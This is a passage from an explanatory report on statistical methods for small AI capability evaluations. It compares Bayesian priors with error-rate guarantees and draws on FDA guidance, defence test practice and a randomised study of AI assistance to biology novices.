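In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy under the Bayesian model was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The Bayesian estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. A plain average over all the answers is higher, at about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. This difference comes from the choice of estimand, since an evaluator who wants both domains to count equally can average the two scores without a prior.

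Another example used GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, with four AI models and about ten runs per task. The AI models usually either passed or failed every run of a task. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not.

Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach gives reliable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, but they did not run simulations to measure the error rates of tests that small. Their example of scarce data had few runs per task but 11,650 runs in total. Other work, including simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, supports the claim better. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their hierarchical model for small sets of related prompts reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

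In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is risky for small samples. Suppose the new model in the running example solves 1 of 10 tasks. With a uniform prior, its interval is so wide that it contains the predecessor's, so the models are equivalent by this rule. But the same posterior gives a 32% chance that the new model's success rate is at least 20%. The evaluator should use that probability instead of the rule.

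### How much the prior can change

Critics object that priors are subjective, and here the developer who chooses the prior also wants the model to pass. After 6 successes in 20 trials, the probability that the new model's success rate is at least 20% is 89% with a uniform prior, but about 4% if the developer pools the old and new results.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian states the prior openly, so others can criticise it. They add that a uniform prior is often unreasonable too, because evaluators usually know whether a benchmark is easy or hard. They recommend mildly informative priors and a *prior predictive check*, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior and sees whether they look plausible.

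Their coding and reasoning example shows why such checks matter. Under the prior, the log-odds of the two domains would typically be within about 0.1 of their common average, but they turned out to be 1.8 apart. The example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed the prior. With only 20 answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together and hidden a large difference.

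Being open about the prior is a good answer when the data can correct a bad prior, but a weaker one in a small test after a capability jump. Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on models from the same family or developer, and a jump makes that information unreliable. An evaluator can address the objection by clearing a model only if the conclusion also holds under the prior of someone who expects a jump. It would hold after 10 successes in 100 but not after 6 in 20, and in the second case the evaluator should report that the results do not settle the question.

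### The case for guarantees

A test with a 5% type I error rate has at most a 5% chance of clearing a model at or above the threshold, regardless of how the predecessor performed or what the developer believes. A regulator can check this limit from the test plan without agreeing with the developer on a prior. This makes the approach attractive when the parties don't trust each other.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small AI evaluations, also takes this side. It concedes, however, that one of the intervals it recommends counts in favour of Bayesian methods.

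In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) objects that an error rate is not the probability that a claim is true. Ji also objects that planners who avoid priors still base their sample sizes on guesses from earlier studies, without stating how uncertain those guesses are.

Both points are correct, but a bad guess used only for planning can reduce the test's power without raising its error rate. Very small tests remain a weakness, since a developer with 20 runs can clear almost no models and must then pay for more runs or accept the safeguards.

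Neither a known error rate nor a Bayesian analysis protects against unrepresentative tasks or weak elicitation.

### Using a prior to choose the test

An evaluator can use a prior to plan the test and leave it out of the conclusion. *Bayesian experimental design* does the planning formally. For each possible design *d*, the evaluator computes

*U*(*d*) = Σ_*y* P(*y* | *d*) × max_*a* E[*u*(*a*, *p*) | *y*, *d*] − cost of *d*

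Here *y* is a possible result, *a* is the decision the developer would then make, and *u* is the value of that decision if the true success rate is *p*. The best design has the highest *U*.

The developer's rule of clearing a model when the probability of danger is below 5% implies that wrongly clearing a model is 19 times as bad as imposing safeguards unnecessarily. Under the trend forecast, a 100-task test has a 24% chance of correctly clearing the model, and a 1,000-task test has a 43% chance. The 900 extra tasks are therefore worth buying if they cost less than about a fifth as much as the safeguards.

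The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) applies the idea to weapons that armed forces buy in stages. If the only major change in the new stage is better night vision, testers should use most of their runs to compare day with night and few to compare sun with rain, because the earlier results for weather should still hold. An evaluator of a frontier model can rarely say which abilities have stayed the same, and so should include some runs in every condition.

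Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, judges knowledge by how much it affects operations, so rough knowledge of an important characteristic can be more useful than precise knowledge of an unimportant one. By this standard, the evaluator should stop measuring a model that is clearly at 60% and use the remaining runs on one that might be at 15% or 25%.

### A randomised trial with two analyses

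*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) combined a randomised design with a Bayesian reanalysis to study whether AI models help beginners carry out laboratory work that could be misused. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the other, 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

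The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The graders did not know who had used AI. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial showed no significant effect but could not rule out a large one.

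The planners had expected success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The planners' wrong guess left the trial underpowered but did not bias the comparison.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. In a separate analysis of intermediate steps, the probability that AI users got further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

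The two results are compatible. The main analysis counts only people who finished all three core tasks, and nine such people provide little information. The Bayesian analysis also uses partial success, and it estimates the effect on a single task. Randomisation supports both analyses, because only chance decided which beginners received AI.

The reanalysis is still weaker evidence than a planned one. The researchers chose the statistical model after seeing the results, although other statistical models gave similar pooled estimates. They also treated the five tasks as a sample of all such tasks, and five is too few to learn much about how the benefit of AI varies between tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst-case risk, and the AI models they tested are now far behind the frontier.

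### Merging the phases of a defence test

Defence testers have a related problem when they test one system in successive phases. In the Stryker study, operational tests alone provided too little data for some vehicles. Yet nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability used only the last phase of testing, according to *Improving Reliability Estimates* from IDA, a research institute that supports the Pentagon's test office.

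Freeman and colleagues, in a group led by Virginia Tech, have developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors, developmental tests, live-fire tests, simulations and operational tests. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports that the group had a working application that lets testers run these analyses themselves.

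A simple version shows how the merging works. Suppose a vehicle breaks down at an unknown rate λ per mile, and the testers describe λ by a Gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *k* breakdowns in *t* miles, the update is

Gamma(*a*, *b*) → Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *t*)

The average rate is then (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*). The Stryker medical vehicle, for example, drove 1,967 operational miles without a serious breakdown. Suppose it had 10 breakdowns in 20,000 miles of developmental tests. The testers can use that record in several ways. The adjustment in the table reduces the distance between breakdowns by 37%, the drop analysts found when soldiers drove.

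| Use of the developmental record | Estimated miles per breakdown |
|---|---|
| Full weight, no adjustment | about 2,200 |
| Full weight, adjusted for soldiers' driving | about 1,460 |
| Half weight, adjusted | about 1,650 |

In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) compared several such approaches on the Stryker data and measured how each assumption changed the results. They found the methods promising but stressed that testers need to justify their assumptions carefully.

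In its guidance on Bayesian methods, DOT&E says that testers should always use earlier data to decide which conditions to test. It is more cautious about using earlier data in the estimate itself, and says that testers should weight those data by relevance, avoid priors so strong that new data can hardly change the estimate, and check how sensitive the result is to the prior.

The group has also considered systems that learn. In *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022) ran the same image-recognition program on a cheap drone and a more expensive one as both watched the same street for cars. They proposed a network of conditional probabilities to carry evidence from the cheaper drone's test to the other's. They published no detection rates, so the proposal remains a framework.

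Merging data from different test phases is easier to defend than borrowing data from a predecessor, because the system stays largely the same and testers can measure how the conditions differ. An AI evaluator can use the same approach to combine cheap and expensive tests of one model, such as short automated tasks and long trials with human users. Giving some tasks in both forms lets the evaluator measure the difference between them.

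### What drug and device regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) notes that earlier generations of a device can provide good prior information when the modifications are minor. It advises manufacturers to agree on the prior with the agency before the trial, to include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones, and not to switch between Bayesian and ordinary analysis once the trial has started.

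The agency also wants to know the Bayesian plan's error rates. The manufacturer simulates the trial with the true rate fixed at the borderline value, where the device should just fail, and then at several other plausible rates. The share of simulated trials that the device passes at the borderline value is the type I error rate. If it is too high, the manufacturer can require a higher posterior probability for the device to pass, discount the old data or enlarge the trial. FDA staff may accept a somewhat higher error rate when the prior information is good, and they may ask how the conclusions change under other priors.

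Two of the agency's checks would expose a bad prior in the running example. The first is that the developer's claim should have a lower probability before any new data than the probability required for success. If the developer carries over the predecessor's results unchanged, the claim that the new model is below 20% starts at 99.5%. Success requires only 95%, so the model would pass without a single run. The claim starts at 84% under the robust prior and at 53% under the trend forecast.

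The other check is the effective sample size,

ESS = *n* × *V*₁/*V*₂

where *n* is the number of new results, *V*₁ is the posterior variance without borrowing, and *V*₂ is the posterior variance with it. The difference ESS − *n* is the number of borrowed results, and the agency considers the prior possibly too strong if this exceeds *n*. If the new model solves 2 of 20 tasks and the developer pools all the old results, it borrows the equivalent of 112 results to supplement 20.

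The FDA's latest guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is a non-binding draft from January 2026. In a short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency asks companies to specify and justify the prior in advance, explain its influence on the results, and generally use simulations to show how the trial would perform.

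The FDA's draft guidance allows two standards. As Ji explains, a company can set its posterior threshold to keep the type I error rate within the usual limit. If the FDA agrees, the company can instead use Bayesian measures, such as the probability of a correct decision averaged over a prior. Some Bayesians dislike the first option. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls that option's prominence discouraging, and Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell's argument that mixing the two standards causes confusion.

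For frontier models, the first option is the safer default, because nobody has a well-tested prior for the size of the next capability jump.

### A simulation plan for the running example

The developer can apply the same procedure before it tests the new model:

1. Write down the threshold, the task sample, the test conditions, the prior, the cutoff and any stopping rule.
2. Choose the true success rates to simulate: 10% for no improvement, 30% for a moderate jump and 60% for a large one. Add 20%, where a model that should not pass is most likely to do so.
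3. Generate 10,000 artificial tests at each rate, with the same families of related tasks as the real test.
4. Apply the planned analysis to each test, and record how often it clears the model and how many runs it uses.
5. Repeat the simulation with other priors and other correlations within families.

With 10,000 tests, the simulation measures an error rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. For 100 independent tasks with one run each, the simulation should reproduce the results of an exact calculation.

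| Analysis | Clears the model after at most | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New results only | 13 successes | 88% | 4.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Robust prior | 18 successes | 99.5% | 36% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| Full pooling | 20 successes | 99.9% | 56% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |

At a true rate of 60%, all three analyses lead to the right decision, and a sequential test would reach it after about nine runs. At 30%, borrowing does little harm with 100 tasks, but with 20 tasks the analysis using the robust prior cleared the model 11% of the time. A developer who simulated only true rates of 10%, 30% and 60% might therefore choose the robust prior and overlook its 36% error rate at the threshold.

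Related tasks raise these figures. Suppose the 100 tasks come from 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, and success rates vary between families according to a Beta distribution. The ordinary test then clears a model with a true rate at the threshold about 18% of the time instead of 4.7%. The analysis with the robust prior clears a model with a true rate of 30% about 7% of the time instead of 0.5%.

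To bring the ordinary test's error rate back below 5%, the developer has to lower the cutoff from 13 successes to 8. The test then clears a model with a true rate of 10% only about 42% of the time. If that is too low, the developer needs tasks from more families, and can rerun the simulation to find out how many before paying for them.
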